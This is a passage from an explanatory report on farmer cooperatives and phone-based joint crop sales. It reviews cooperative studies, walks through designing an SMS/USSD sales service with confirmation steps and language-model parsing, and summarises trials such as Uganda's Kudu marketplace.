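Their prices were also 24 to 26 percent higher, but the evidence for this was weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the farmers' circumstances and earlier prices. Neither the text messages alone nor the messages combined with advances had a significant effect. The second result is puzzling because those groups could pay the same advances. The trial is a good reason to try advances elsewhere, but it does not settle how well they work, because the household results on sales come from only 185 farmers.

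In the maize example, a 30 percent advance would be about $24 per farmer, so the group would have to borrow nearly $500 before selling anything. It would owe interest on the loan and bear the loss if the buyer failed to pay. A larger advance would help farmers more, but it could exceed the final price if the market fell. Batsil Maya pays its members in full on delivery, and it still lost half its coffee deliveries when traders offered more.

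Relying on reputation costs less money. A farmer who leaves the group for a trader's offer of 28 cents gains $3 today but loses $15 if the group excludes them from the next sale. The threat of exclusion works only if members expect another sale and are willing to turn away a neighbour or a cousin. Pitts and colleagues considered expulsion infeasible in the part of Mexico they studied.

Sharing labour may also strengthen farmers' loyalty to their cooperative. *Farm Labor Networks, Cooperatives and Fair Trade*, a study of a coffee cooperative in northern Peru, found that growers who made more use of *choba-choba*, a system of cooperative labour much like the old Korean *dure*, sold less coffee to outsiders. It could also be that loyal growers are more willing to share labour. Either way, a group that relies on reputation will find it harder to admit newcomers, because nobody can vouch for them.

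Members of a smaller group know one another better and have fewer people to worry about, but they also have fewer people to share the cost of the lorry. In a group of eight, each member earns only $1.50 more than by selling at the farm gate, and that gain disappears if one person leaves. A group of twelve can lose four members and still earn more than the usual farm-gate price.

Telling members what the others plan to do could make a larger group more dependable. Aflagah and colleagues tested this with 79 groundnut cooperatives in Senegal. They asked all the members how much they planned to sell through their cooperative. In randomly chosen cooperatives, the researchers then announced the total at a meeting before the selling season. Some of these groups also heard how many members planned to sell 100 kilograms, how many planned to sell 200, and so on.

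The announcements increased sales through the group, mainly in larger cooperatives. The effect more than doubled when they included a breakdown of individual plans as well as the total. Farmers with little land seemed to earn more as a result, but the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences. Plans cost little to collect, and a phone service could gather them. But members may not want to reveal their plans, because a neighbour who knows the size of their harvest may ask for a share of the income.

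### What cooperatives have achieved

Simply comparing cooperative members with other farmers is misleading, because people who join cooperatives often have more land and live closer to a market. Bernard, Taffesse and Gabre-Madhin (2008), in *Impact of cooperatives on smallholders' commercialization behavior*, tried to remove this bias using a 2005 survey of 7,186 rural households in Ethiopia. They excluded cooperatives that farmers had founded themselves, since villages that organise their own may be unusually enterprising. They then compared 150 cooperative members with households from a pool of 1,702 in villages without a cooperative, matched on characteristics including land, livestock, education and crops.

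Members received 7.2 to 8.9 percent more for their cereals. On a $66 sale, that would be about $5, a third of the gain in the invented example. When the researchers left out cooperatives founded by charities, the estimate fell to around 6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Matching also cannot rule out every hidden difference, such as skill at bargaining.

The members did not sell a larger share of their harvest than the other households. Sales tended to be higher among members with more land and lower among those with less. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a better price let poorer families keep more grain to eat. This helps a family short of food, although it makes it harder for the group to fill a lorry. The quantity a group sells is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps its members.

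Training can make farmers more willing to sell together, but it is harder to show that they earn more. IFPRI's *Strengthening rural producer organizations* (2015) reports that a marketing course for 49 farmer groups in Senegal increased members' willingness to sell jointly, compared with 26 groups that did not take it. The change spread to members who had not attended.

Kassie, Asnake and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with 1,560 households in northwest Ethiopia, reported in *Enabling sesame farmers through the provision of market information and collective action*. Satisfaction with group marketing rose by 11 percent among farmers who received market information and by 22 percent among those who also had training in collective action. Farmers can be satisfied with a group before it affects their household's income, and the researchers recommended longer studies.

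### Who tends to miss out

Bernard and colleagues report that only 17 percent of households in Ethiopian villages with a cooperative belonged to it. In their matched regions, members averaged 2.1 hectares of land, compared with 1.3 for households in villages without a cooperative. Women headed about 10 percent of member households and 17 percent of the others. Cooperatives also tended to be in places with fairly good access to markets, where hiring a lorry is cheaper and a farmer can more easily sell without a group.

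Farmers with the least to sell often need a group most, because they cannot fill a vehicle alone. But they also need the most partners, and the larger the group, the harder it is for members to trust that everyone will deliver. Aflagah and colleagues call this a possible "coordination-based poverty trap". An organiser in a hurry can fill the vehicle more easily by recruiting a few larger farmers instead.

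Late payment also excludes people. Before the Ugandan trial, Hill and colleagues found that more patient members were more likely to sell through the group if it paid only after the sale, but patience made no such difference in groups that paid on delivery. Some apparent impatience may reflect poverty, as when a family needs money for medicine this week.

*Digital farmer networks boost collective bargaining power in Uganda* (Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, 2026) reports on a study of 653 bean farmers. Digital networks linking farmers to markets increased their ability to act together, especially in group marketing, but the gap between men and women in leadership and participation remained, and on some measures widened.

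## Arranging a joint sale over basic phones, step by step

There is no public information about how Dure works beyond its purpose and its use of basic phones. Missing details include its languages, its model and the messages a farmer sends and receives.

Any service that arranges joint sales by phone has to go through much the same steps, with the same choices at each one. It enrols farmers, takes their offers, combines the offers into a lot, finds a buyer and gets each farmer's agreement. Then somebody weighs the produce and pays for it.

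### Enrolling farmers

To take part, a farmer must give their name, village, main crop, preferred language and a way to receive money. An organiser can collect these details at a village meeting, or farmers can enter them through a USSD menu. The menu is cheaper and can open to a whole country at once. A meeting takes up an organiser's day, but the organiser can also explain the deductions, weigh a typical sack, and notice that two villages in the district share a name. A mistake such as recording the wrong village may go unnoticed until a lorry is sent there weeks later.

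Farmers could also enter details by speaking. In MIT Solve's *Farmer Digitization Platform* (2025), the application for Numanac, a Massachusetts company, describes software that turns farmers' spoken logs into structured data. This would save farmers a lot of typing, but names of people and places are among the hardest words for software to recognise.

Unlike an advice line, which is useful to a single caller, a joint sale needs several farmers in the same area to take part. The lorry in the earlier example needed at least eight with maize ready at the same time. According to Vota (2026), about 5 percent of farmers in Sub-Saharan Africa actively use digital advisory services. At that rate, a village of 150 farmers would have seven or eight users, and some of them would have nothing to sell in any given week. A joint-sale service therefore has good reason to enrol whole producer groups instead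 of advertising to individuals.

When relatives share a phone, its number doesn't show which of them is selling. The service can give each farmer a PIN, but people forget PINs. It can instead start each exchange with a list of names, but then anyone holding the phone can offer someone else's maize. Texts also stay in the inbox, where a husband or a creditor can read them. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) lets women list produce anonymously on its Farm2Go marketplace. A joint sale can hide a farmer's name from the buyer, who sees only one lot, but the neighbours standing round the scale can still see who is selling.

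### Taking an offer

An offer gives the crop, the amount, the place and the date. The service can fill in the place from the enrolment record, so the farmer only has to supply the other three.

A farmer can text the crop, amount and day as a fixed code, such as "M 3 FRI" for three sacks of maize on Friday. Software reads this easily, but the farmer has to remember that M means maize and not millet, and a card listing the codes soon gets lost. Farmers don't need a card if they text in ordinary words, but people spell those in many ways.

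A USSD menu requires no spelling, because the farmer presses 1 for maize and then enters the number of sacks. Each screen can carry up to 182 Latin characters, more than many small phones display at once. The exchange normally leaves nothing in the inbox, which protects privacy on a shared phone but gives the farmer no proof of the offer. A service can provide that proof by confirming menu offers by text. When a menu fails, it usually leaves many unfinished offers from places with a weak signal, where the connection dropped after the farmer chose a crop but before they entered a quantity.

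Farmers can answer a voice menu with the keypad, so the service needs recorded prompts, not speech recognition. But callers forget long lists, so if one recording offers twelve crops, many will choose the last one they heard or hang up.

A text message holds 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits. The standard phone alphabet uses seven bits per character, so 160 characters fit. Scripts outside it, such as Amharic, generally need sixteen bits per character, so only 70 fit. The lower limit can also apply to languages written in Latin letters, because a single hooked ɗ in Hausa or dotted ọ in Yoruba puts the whole message into the sixteen-bit format. Many people type a plain d or o instead, so the software has to accept both spellings.

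Phones can join several texts into one message, but each part then holds only 153 or 67 characters because it also carries data for putting the parts in order. Networks usually charge for each part.

Prices vary by country, but at one cent a text, sending each of twenty farmers five texts during a sale would cost $1. At five cents a text, it would cost $5, compared with the $300 that the twenty farmers in the earlier example gained between them. A three-minute automated call to each farmer at five cents a minute would add $3 each time the service called the group.

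The cost of replying can be a bigger problem. A farmer with no airtime cannot answer, and the service cannot distinguish that silence from a refusal. The service can arrange with the phone company to pay for replies, or let farmers ring, hang up before the call connects, and wait for an automated call back.

### From a misspelt text to a confirmed offer

One of the twenty farmers might mean to send "nina mahindi gunia 3 ijumaa", Swahili for "I have maize, 3 sacks, Friday", but misspell "mahindi" (maize) as "mahidi".

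The text arrives with the sender's number and the time. Software looks up the number in the enrolment list, which also gives the farmer's collection point and notes that a sack there holds about 100 kilograms. It then compares the words in the text with its lists of crops, units and days.

"Mahidi" is not on the crop list, so the software counts the letters it would have to add, remove or change to turn the word into each name on the list. Programmers call this number the edit distance. "Mahindi" is one letter away, while "maharage", the word for beans, is five away. A sensible rule is to accept a match only if exactly one crop is within one letter.

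The software converts three sacks to 300 kilograms and "ijumaa" to the date of the coming Friday. It stores the farmer's number, the crop, the weight, the collection point and the date, and marks the offer as unconfirmed. It also keeps the original text so that a person can trace any mistake.

The farmer then gets a reply in Swahili meaning "Maize, 3 sacks (300 kg), Friday 9 July. Reply 1 if right, 2 to change." The English version is 70 characters long, which is the most that a single text in Amharic can hold, so an Amharic message of that length would have no room for the name of the collection point. When the farmer replies 1, the software marks the offer as confirmed.

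All of this takes only ordinary code and a few word lists. The code can also handle some typing mistakes specific to basic phones. On many keypads, the key for 3 also types d, e and f, so a farmer who presses it three times instead of four sends "gunia f" instead of "gunia 3". The software can treat the f as a probable 3 and prompt the farmer to confirm.

A language model becomes useful when farmers write as they would to a friend. A farmer might offer "about three sacks, more if my brother brings his, once the rain stops". Matching that message against a list of crops and days would miss most of it, but a model can pick out the three sacks and the possible extra, and detect that the date is missing.

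The model may fill the gap with a likely date instead of leaving it blank. To guard against this, a developer can make the model answer in fixed fields, each of which may be "not given". Ordinary code then checks that the crop is on the list, the date is in the future, and the quantity is plausible for that farmer. If a field is blank, the service texts a question.

Some messages will still need a person to check them. If one in ten does, a sale by twenty farmers would produce two, which a group's secretary can easily handle. A service arranging 1,000 such sales a week would have 2,000 messages to check, or about 33 hours' work at a minute each.

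The workload would vary by season. Farmers who used WeFarm, an SMS service that has since ended, asked noticeably more questions about markets and prices during the planting and harvest seasons, according to Sheff of the data-science charity DataKind. Offers to sell would probably be even more seasonal, since most farmers have nothing to sell until they harvest.

### Why farmers should confirm every offer

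Suppose a service reads each offer correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all twenty offers in a sale correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so nearly two in three such sales would contain at least one mistake.

Asking farmers to confirm their offers makes it much more likely that all twenty are right. If farmers catch nine errors in ten and the service records their corrections properly, only 0.5 percent of offers remain wrong. The chance that all twenty are right is then 0.995 to the power of twenty, or about 90 percent.

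| Share of errors that farmers catch | Offers still wrong | Sales with all twenty offers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Half | 2.5% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 90% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.05% | 99% |

The 95 percent here is the share of offers the model reads entirely correctly. A developer might instead report that a model gets each fact right 95 percent of the time. With four facts in an offer, that model would read only about 81 percent of offers correctly, and it would get all twenty offers right in fewer than 2 percent of sales.

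Errors also tend to come in groups. If the software does not recognize the local word for a half-sized sack, it will misread the report of every farmer in the village who uses that word. For the same average accuracy, grouped errors would leave more sales free of mistakes but make the bad ones much worse.

Overstating a farmer's maize can do more harm than understating it. If the service records one farmer's 300 kilograms as 30, the expected load falls from 6,000 kilograms to 5,730, and the sale still covers the cost of the lorry. If it records 3,000, the expected load rises to 8,700 kilograms, and the organiser may promise a buyer 2.7 tonnes of maize that do not exist. A simple upper limit based on how much land each farmer has would catch most overstatements.

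Farmers may catch fewer than nine errors in ten. Nineteen confirmations in twenty will be correct, so farmers may get into the habit of pressing 1 without reading. The service could ask them to type the number of sacks again, which takes longer but makes them check it. For farmers who cannot read, an automated call can repeat the offer aloud.

### Speech and languages with little data

Speech recognition could let a farmer say the name of a village instead of finding it in a list of two hundred. But the software learns from recordings, and there are few in many of the languages small farmers speak.

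Speech recognition has improved quickly. In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of open models that transcribe more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that the largest model got fewer than 10 characters in 100 wrong in 78 percent of those languages, but in only 36 percent of those with less than ten hours of training recordings.

Even that standard is loose for selling maize. "Mahindi gunia tatu" (three sacks of maize) has 18 characters including spaces, so an error rate of 10 percent would leave about two wrong. Two wrong letters in "mahindi" would probably do no harm, but two in "tatu" (three) could turn it into "tano" (five). Ordinary phone calls also carry a narrower range of sound than studio recordings, and a farmer may be calling from a windy field.

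A service can make speech recognition easier by asking one question at a time, because recognizing one of ten crops is much simpler than transcribing anything a caller might say. Callers can also enter quantities on the keypad and use speech only for names.

Better recordings would also help. In 2025, the African Next Voices project published about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including conversations about farming. A model trained on such material is more likely to recognise words that rarely come up in news broadcasts or religious texts.

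Language models, which work on text, have also tended to do worse in smaller languages. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages published in 2025, found that models scored much lower in those languages than in English or French. Translating the questions into English first narrowed the gap for some of the larger models.

Current models are much stronger than the ones in that study, and a text message offering maize is much simpler than the mathematics problems in IrokoBench. A few hundred real text messages from the district would be a better test for a farm-sales service, because they would show whether a model knows the local units, which general benchmarks are unlikely to cover.

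Farm-advice services have already run into some of these problems. Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company, answers farmers' questions by phone call. *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that the service gave relevant advice on maize and cassava. Its valued features included support for several languages and the chance to review the advice after the call. The company was still working on the speed and clarity of the speech and on local dialects. A sales service has even more reason to send a text after each call, since the farmer may need to prove what was agreed.

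*FarmPhone*, an application to MIT Solve, proposes automated calls that use language models, for farmers with basic phones and little schooling. It describes the system as able to understand predefined voice commands. Limiting farmers to such commands is sensible for a sale, where "yes" and "no" have to be unmistakable.

Other services mostly send information to farmers, which is easier. *Kenyan agritech wins US$50,000 Innovate Africa grant* (Okafor, 2026) describes solar-powered cameras that spot pests and diseases in the field, after which farmers get a text with treatment advice in their own language. *Kenya AI challenge ends with Ksh.500,000 prize pool* (Citizen Digital, 2026) lists among the winners AngaWatch, a greenhouse system that sends advice by WhatsApp or SMS in English and Kiswahili. Neither service has to interpret a farmer's spelling to send an alert, whereas a joint sale depends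 on what farmers send back.

Many tools for small farmers still don't work on basic phones. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes advice on crops, pests, weather and markets in local languages, but the farmers use basic smartphones to get it. By contrast, a farm-advice proposal in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection from the UN's telecoms agency, the ITU, requires access by voice, SMS and USSD.

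### Making up the load

Once farmers have confirmed their offers, ordinary code can sort them by crop, quality, collection point and date, and add up the weights. Quality is the hardest to establish by phone. A farmer can say whether the maize is dry, but may be wrong or too optimistic, and one damp sack can spoil the grain around it. The service can record the farmer's answer as provisional and leave the decision to someone with a moisture meter at the collection point.

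The farmers may also be ready on different dates. Suppose fourteen of the twenty are ready on Friday and the other six not until Tuesday. The fourteen have 4,200 kilograms between them, well above the 2,250 needed to cover the $180 lorry. The six have only 1,800, too little to cover a second trip.

If the lorry leaves on Friday, the fourteen earn about $77 each and the six get $66 each from a trader at the farm gate. If everyone waits until Tuesday, all twenty earn $81 each. Waiting earns each of the six $15 more but each of the fourteen less than $4 more, and the fourteen also go four more days without cash. Together the farmers gain $144 by waiting.

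If the software maximises the group's total income, it will tell everyone to wait, and farmers who need money by the weekend may drop out. Filling the lorry as soon as possible will keep leaving the same slow or remote farms behind. The group has to choose between these rules, preferably before the harvest, when nobody knows which one will favour them. A language model could explain the options in plain words, but it has no special authority to pick one.

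### Finding a buyer and getting consent

A service can start with the farmers' offers and look for a buyer, or start with a buyer's order and look for farmers. In 2019, Somers described a plan of the second type called SokoShare, the winning idea at a hackathon at MIT's business school. It would take an order from a Kenyan supermarket and divide it among small farmers by SMS. Starting with an order means nobody collects maize that has no buyer. But a large buyer may want the same quantity every week, and farmers who harvest once or twice a year cannot supply that without storage.

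Starting with offers suits a glut at harvest, when many farmers have the same crop to sell. The organiser can text the total to several buyers and ask each for a price, a collection date and a payment date. Buyers usually have better phones than the farmers and can fill in a form. Code can rank their prices, but someone local should know which buyers pay late. The typical failure is that a buyer offers 30 cents by text, then finds fault with the grain when the lorry arrives.

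Each farmer then has to agree to the actual terms, because offering three sacks doesn't mean agreeing to sell them at whatever price the organiser finds. In the earlier example, the text could be "Buyer pays 30c/kg, lorry costs 3c/kg. You get about $81 on Tuesday. Reply 1 to join or 2 to refuse by 6pm." At 106 characters, this fits in one text in Latin letters, but an Amharic message of the same length would need two.

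Each farmer earns $81 only if all twenty deliver. If five drop out, the other fifteen share the cost of the lorry and earn $78 each. It would be safer to promise at least $78 in the message and cancel the sale if fewer than fifteen farmers agree. Even then, farmers could sell elsewhere after agreeing, and software cannot stop them.

The service should treat a farmer's failure to reply as a refusal, even if that is inconvenient for the organiser. The farmer may have a flat battery or no signal, or a daughter may have taken the phone to school. If the service treats silence as consent, the organiser learns that a farmer never agreed only when the farmer does not turn up. A voice call will reach some of those who have not replied, and a neighbour can find others.

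### Weighing, payment and the record

Once the sacks arrive, the sale continues in person at the scale. A farmer who offered 300 kilograms may bring 288, so payment has to be based on the measured weight. An organiser can enter that weight through a phone menu while the farmer watches, and the service can text it to the farmer before the sack goes on the lorry.

Without such a receipt, farmers and cooperatives may argue over the agreed price or the weight of the crop. *AgUnity*, an application to MIT Solve for an app serving remote farming communities, describes such disputes and blames them on corruption or a lack of proper documents. A text receipt cannot prove that the scale was accurate, but it gives the farmer evidence if anyone changes the number later.

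The buyer's scale provides a second check. If the village recorded 6,000 kilograms and the buyer finds 5,940, the difference is worth $18, or 90 cents for each farmer. Grain spills and dries, so the group might accept a loss of 1 percent and share it in proportion to the weight each farmer contributed. A loss of 5 percent on every trip would suggest a faulty scale or theft.

Once the group has settled the weights, ordinary code can work out each farmer's payment.

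With mobile money, nobody has to carry $1,800 in cash back to the village. But if a woman enrols with her husband's number, the money for her maize goes into his account, and fraudsters can send texts that look like payment notices. The service should tell farmers to check their balance through the phone company's own menu, and give them the number of a person to ring if the money is missing.

If the finished record shows a history of full deliveries, it might also help a farmer get a loan for seed. KaLi, another winner of the Kenyan contest, helps lenders assess farmers using information such as cooperative delivery records and mobile-money transactions, instead of relying mainly on property the farmers can pledge. But the finished record would also show poor harvests, and a farmer who signed up to share a lorry has not agreed to show a bank three years of income. The service should get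 the farmer's separate permission before passing anything to a lender, and should delete what it no longer needs.

### SokoSense and similar services

SokoSense, another of the leading entries in Kenya, also works on basic phones and gives farmers market prices, borrowing rates and AI-generated advice by SMS and USSD. Citizen Digital does not mention any way for farmers to combine their produce.

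That makes SokoSense much easier to run. A farmer who asks for the price of maize gets an answer whether or not anyone else in the village has signed up, and a mistake affects only that farmer. But knowing the price in town does not help a farmer with three sacks pay for a lorry to take them there.

A group could use the borrowing rates to work out whether a member who needs cash at once would do better to borrow and wait for the joint sale or to sell to a trader now. If the trader offers $66 and the joint sale would bring $81, a farmer who borrows $66 for a month at 10 percent would pay $6.60 in interest and still be $8.40 better off by waiting. At 25 percent a month, the interest would be $16.50, which is more than the extra $15 from the joint sale, so selling to the trader would be better.

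Several other designs do try to combine produce. MIT Solve's *Listo* describes a marketplace that is open to basic phones and smartphones and alerts users to nearby offers and demand. Creamer Media's *AI solution boosts farming capacity market access* (2026) reports that Farmflex, an e-commerce platform, will let small farms pool their supply to meet large orders.

| Service | How farmers reach it | Main job | Does it combine produce? |
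|---|---|---|---|
| Dure | Basic phone, channel unknown | Coordinating joint sales | Yes |
| SokoSense | SMS and USSD | Prices, borrowing rates and advice | None reported |
| SokoShare (2019 plan) | App and SMS | Dividing supermarket orders among farmers | Yes |
| Listo | SMS, voice or smartphone | Linking farmers with local buyers | Yes, according to the applicants |
| Farmflex | Online marketplace | Reaching larger and more distant buyers | Planned |

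The Kenyan contest lasted two months rather than a weekend, and its organisers chose 100 developers from more than 600 applicants. Agricultural organisations set the problems and supplied data, technical guidance and feedback while the teams were building. The organisers promised the winners further help with testing through the network of Mercy Corps AgriFin, a programme that works on digital services for farmers.

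SokoSense could probably add a menu for joint sales without much new software, since it already gives farmers prices by USSD. It would also need someone in each village with a scale, access to a dry store and the phone number of a reliable lorry driver.

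## What trials of phone-based farm markets have found

A phone service can tell farmers what their crop is worth, match them with buyers, or pool their produce for a joint sale. Dure pools produce, but the best-known studies cover price information and matching, which are only part of what a joint sale needs.

### Knowing the price

The most famous evidence that phones help small producers comes from fishing. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) surveyed 300 fishing boats and 15 beach markets every week in Kerala, southern India, where mobile service spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before phones, a crew might land its sardines on a beach where every buyer had already bought, while buyers on the next beach could not get enough fish. With phones, crews could call ahead and choose the better market. Price differences between beaches fell sharply, fish stopped going to waste, and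 the boats' profits rose by about 8 percent. However, phone companies chose which stretch of coast got service first, so the rollout was not randomized, and critics have disputed both the method and the explanation.

*Information from Markets Near and Far* (Aker, 2010) studied grain markets in Niger, where mobile service arrived in stages between 2001 and 2006. Phones explained a 10 to 16 percent reduction in price differences between markets, and the effect was stronger where transport cost more. In an earlier version of the study, Aker attributed the change mainly to grain traders, who could check more markets by phone. Smaller price differences don't necessarily mean that farmers earn more, because prices can fall in some markets as they rise in others.

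Randomised trials of price messages have had mixed results. In *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, Fafchamps and Minten (2012) tested Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that texted prices, weather forecasts and crop advice to farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The trial covered 933 farmers in 100 villages, according to *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. On average, the messages had no statistically significant effect on the price farmers received. Some farmers changed where they sold or how they graded their crops, but these effects were small.

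Hildebrandt, Nyarko and colleagues tested text-message price alerts in a trial with about 1,000 farmers in 100 communities in Ghana. Their 2015 draft, *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and “Bargaining Spillovers”*, reported a lasting increase in prices for farmers who received the alerts and substantial benefits for some who did not. The more cautious version published in 2023 reported that farmers who got the alerts received 9 percent more for their yams in the first year, but that the indirect effects in the second year were uncertain and possibly mixed. The alerts had no effect on the farmers' other crops, according to Nyarko's 2022 draft.

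A newer trial, reported in *Asymmetric Information and Bargaining* (Álvarez Pereira, Schinaia and colleagues, 2025), also found higher prices for growers who received weekly digital updates with market news, farm-gate prices and advice on selling. The trial covered cashew growers in 290 villages across Guinea-Bissau and lasted two trading seasons. Growers who received the updates also spread their sales over more transactions.

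### Why the results differ

Farmers with only a few sacks to sell often can't take them to another market, as fishing crews and grain traders can. Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues (2018), in *Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins*, told potato farmers in West Bengal the wholesale price, but the farmers had no direct access to wholesale markets, so they sold to local middlemen. On average, the information barely changed their sales or revenue, but it made farm-gate prices follow wholesale prices more closely. This presumably helped farmers when wholesale prices were high and hurt them when prices were low.

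Price information is more useful to farmers when they can negotiate. Yam sellers in Ghana commonly bargain, so a farmer who knows the market price can refuse a low offer with more confidence. If the buyer will not negotiate, knowing that the offer is low helps only if the farmer can sell to someone else.

Some trials may also understate the effect of price messages, because farmers in the comparison group may benefit too, narrowing the gap between the groups. A buyer who cannot tell which farmers have seen the market price may raise his offer to all of them. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggested that this happened in Ghana. In Guinea-Bissau, Álvarez Pereira and colleagues found effects on neighbouring villages, which travelling buyers had probably spread.

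### How Kudu matched buyers and sellers

Kudu was a free marketplace in Uganda on which farmers and traders could post offers from a basic phone. Computer scientists at Makerere University in Kampala developed it with Microsoft Research. In *Kudu*, Newman, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) describe how they built and ran the marketplace. *Search Costs, Intermediation, and Trade* (Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz, 2026) reports on its trial, which ran from 2015 to 2018.

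Users could submit the crop, quantity and price by text message, dialled menu, website or phone call. But over six months in 2017 and 2018, call-centre staff collected 98 percent of the offers to buy and 92 percent of the offers to sell, mostly by ringing traders and farmers to ask what they had. Another 5 percent of the offers to sell came through menus and 1 percent by text message.

The software failed on more than 3,000 text messages, including some that copied the instructions word for word. The USSD menus cut users off after two minutes, so staff had to call them back to finish their offers. In January 2018, the company that provided the menus shut down all its USSD services without warning.

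Once Kudu had the offers, its software gave each possible match a score:

score = (buyer's price − seller's price) × quantity − distance × fuel cost per kilometre

The quantity is the smaller of the amount offered and the amount wanted. Suppose a buyer wants six tonnes of maize at 30 cents a kilogram, and a farmer 40 kilometres away offers 300 kilograms at 22 cents. If fuel costs 50 cents a kilometre, the score is the $24 price difference minus $20 for fuel, or $4. Twenty such farmers would score $80 in total if listed separately, but $460 ($480 minus $20) if listed as one lot of six tonnes, because the buyer would make one trip instead of twenty.

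Newman and colleagues planned to have the software bundle small offers in this way but never did so. Agents of AgriNet, a Ugandan brokerage company, did some pooling themselves. They could gather several farmers' crops into one lot, using credit that let them pay half the value on collection and half after the sale. The trial tested this together with the rest of Kudu, so it cannot show the effect of pooling alone.

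Kudu's staff were better at matching than its software. Employees made 67 percent of the successful matches by hand, and the algorithm made the rest. One reason was that the algorithm ran only three times a day for much of the trial, so farmers who needed cash had often sold by the time anyone called them. During the six months studied, only 7 percent of the offers to sell for which Kudu proposed a match led to a deal, or 16 percent of those where the seller still wanted to sell.

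Staff also had information the software lacked, such as who was easy to deal with. They were more likely to match people who shared a language or ethnicity. In late 2017, the developers introduced a version called Kudu AI, which ranked the buyers and suggested five sellers for each, leaving the choice to an employee. Funding ended before the developers could learn much from it.

Even a well-matched deal could fail after the buyer set out. Some buyers met another farmer with the same crop on the way and bought from them instead. Others arrived and demanded a lower price, and some sellers demanded a higher one once the buyer had paid for the trip. More than 80 percent of successful deals were between people less than an hour's travel apart. A broken promise does more harm in a joint sale than in a sale by one farmer, since twenty households may be waiting to sell.

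### Who used Kudu and who gained

The trial was large enough to measure changes in whole markets. Bergquist and colleagues randomly chose half of 110 subcounties, each with about 30,000 people, to receive Kudu with heavy promotion and local support. They collected prices in 236 markets every two weeks and surveyed 1,457 traders and 2,971 farming households.

Traders used Kudu much more than farmers did. In the areas with Kudu, 80 percent of traders posted an offer and 22 percent completed a deal. Among farmers, 26 percent posted an offer and less than 2 percent completed a deal. Lack of awareness explains some of this gap, since only 52 percent of farmers there had heard of Kudu, according to J-PAL's *Building Market Linkages for Smallholder Farmers through a Digital Marketplace in Uganda*. But the difference in size between traders and farmers mattered more. The median trader handled 25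 tonnes of maize a year, about 30 times as much as the median farmer, and the few farmers who sold through Kudu tended to be the largest.

Bergquist and colleagues estimate that Kudu cut the fixed costs of trading between two markets by 20 percent, which was still not enough to make the trip worthwhile for most farmers. A group could pool its harvest to make a load large enough to justify the trip. The trial therefore strengthens the case for trying joint sales, but it also shows that few farmers may respond even to a free service that staff promote in person.

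Two places up to 200 kilometres apart were 6 percentage points more likely to trade maize if both had Kudu, against an average of 16 percent. The price difference between nearby markets was about a tenth smaller, though the evidence for this was weaker. Kudu had no clear effect over longer distances, perhaps because transport cost too much even for traders who had found a buyer. In Niger, by contrast, phones had helped most where transport was expensive. A first phone can replace a long journey to check a price, but most Ugandan traders already had phones.

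The average price of maize did not change overall, but it rose by about 2 percent in areas that grew plenty of maize and seemed to fall by about 1 percent in areas that grew less. Farmers' revenue increased in the high-producing areas, even though few farmers there had used Kudu, because traders from farther away now competed for their crop. Across all the areas with Kudu, revenue was nearly 10 percent higher than in the comparison areas, but that difference could have arisen by chance. Traders' profits fell by 14 percent.

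The trial also tested price messages without the matching service. They had no effect on trade or on price differences between markets. This suggests that traders needed trading partners more than price information, although the result might be different for farmers who bargain over yams.

Kudu drew some of the extra trade away from the comparison areas. Using a model of trade between all the markets, Bergquist and colleagues estimated that Kudu increased trade by 7 percent on the routes it connected but only 1 percent overall. An analysis that ignored the losses elsewhere would have made the overall gain look about two and a half times as large. One weakness of the model is that the 20 percent cut in fixed costs has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

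### Why Kudu closed

Kudu cost about $927,000 to run from May 2015 to March 2018, mostly for salaries. Newman and colleagues verified deals worth just over $1.9 million, so Kudu spent about 49 cents per dollar of trade. Bergquist and colleagues put the trade at $2.7 million, partly because they counted some AgriNet business that never appeared on the platform. Their estimate lowers the cost to 34 cents per dollar. Traders added only about 29 percent to the price they paid for maize, so no realistic commission could have covered either cost.

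These figures exclude later deals between people Kudu had introduced. Of the traders who did business with a match, 43 percent dealt with the same person again, and the later deals totaled seven times the volume of the first. Kudu earned nothing from these deals. Most buyers paid in cash, and staff could not confirm a sale without being there. A basic version without local support would have had to charge about a dollar per listing to break even, which the developers considered too much for farmers.

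In *Evaluating an agricultural mobile marketplace at scale in Uganda*, Fahle suggests paying for such a platform with subscriptions, or with public money because better markets also help people who never use it. The argument for public money is reasonable, but the evidence on its value is weak. Newman and colleagues cite a rough estimate that Kudu produced a net benefit of more than $30 million. That figure depends on a gain of $12.29 for each of more than 900,000 households, with a standard error of $26.66. The 2026 analysis estimates that overall welfare rose by 0.026 percent in the markets with Kudu.

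When the grant ended in March 2018, the call centre closed and trading stopped. The developers later tried a smartphone app that would need far fewer staff, but it never attracted enough users.

A tool like Dure could now automate some of the work that made Kudu expensive. Kudu's staff called farmers themselves to ask what they had to sell, whereas software can call a hundred farmers in an evening. Making these calls is a better reason to use AI than reading the occasional misspelt text. But the staff also vouched for strangers to one another, and one staff member usually began by asking about the other person's family. An automated call would have trouble replacing this part of their work.

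### Closer evidence on pooling

The most relevant trials are those in Uganda and Senegal described earlier, where cash advances and announcements of members' plans increased sales through farmer groups. Those groups already existed, and people rather than software arranged the sales. Neither these trials nor the newer studies of Ethiopian sesame farmers and Ugandan bean farmers separate the effect of software from the effect of selling together.

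### How to test a tool like Dure

There is no public report of a field trial of Dure. A useful trial would need to assign villages at random to three groups. In the first, farmers would arrange joint sales through Dure. In the second, a local organiser would arrange the sales with a phone and a notebook but no AI. In the third, farmers would keep selling as they did before.

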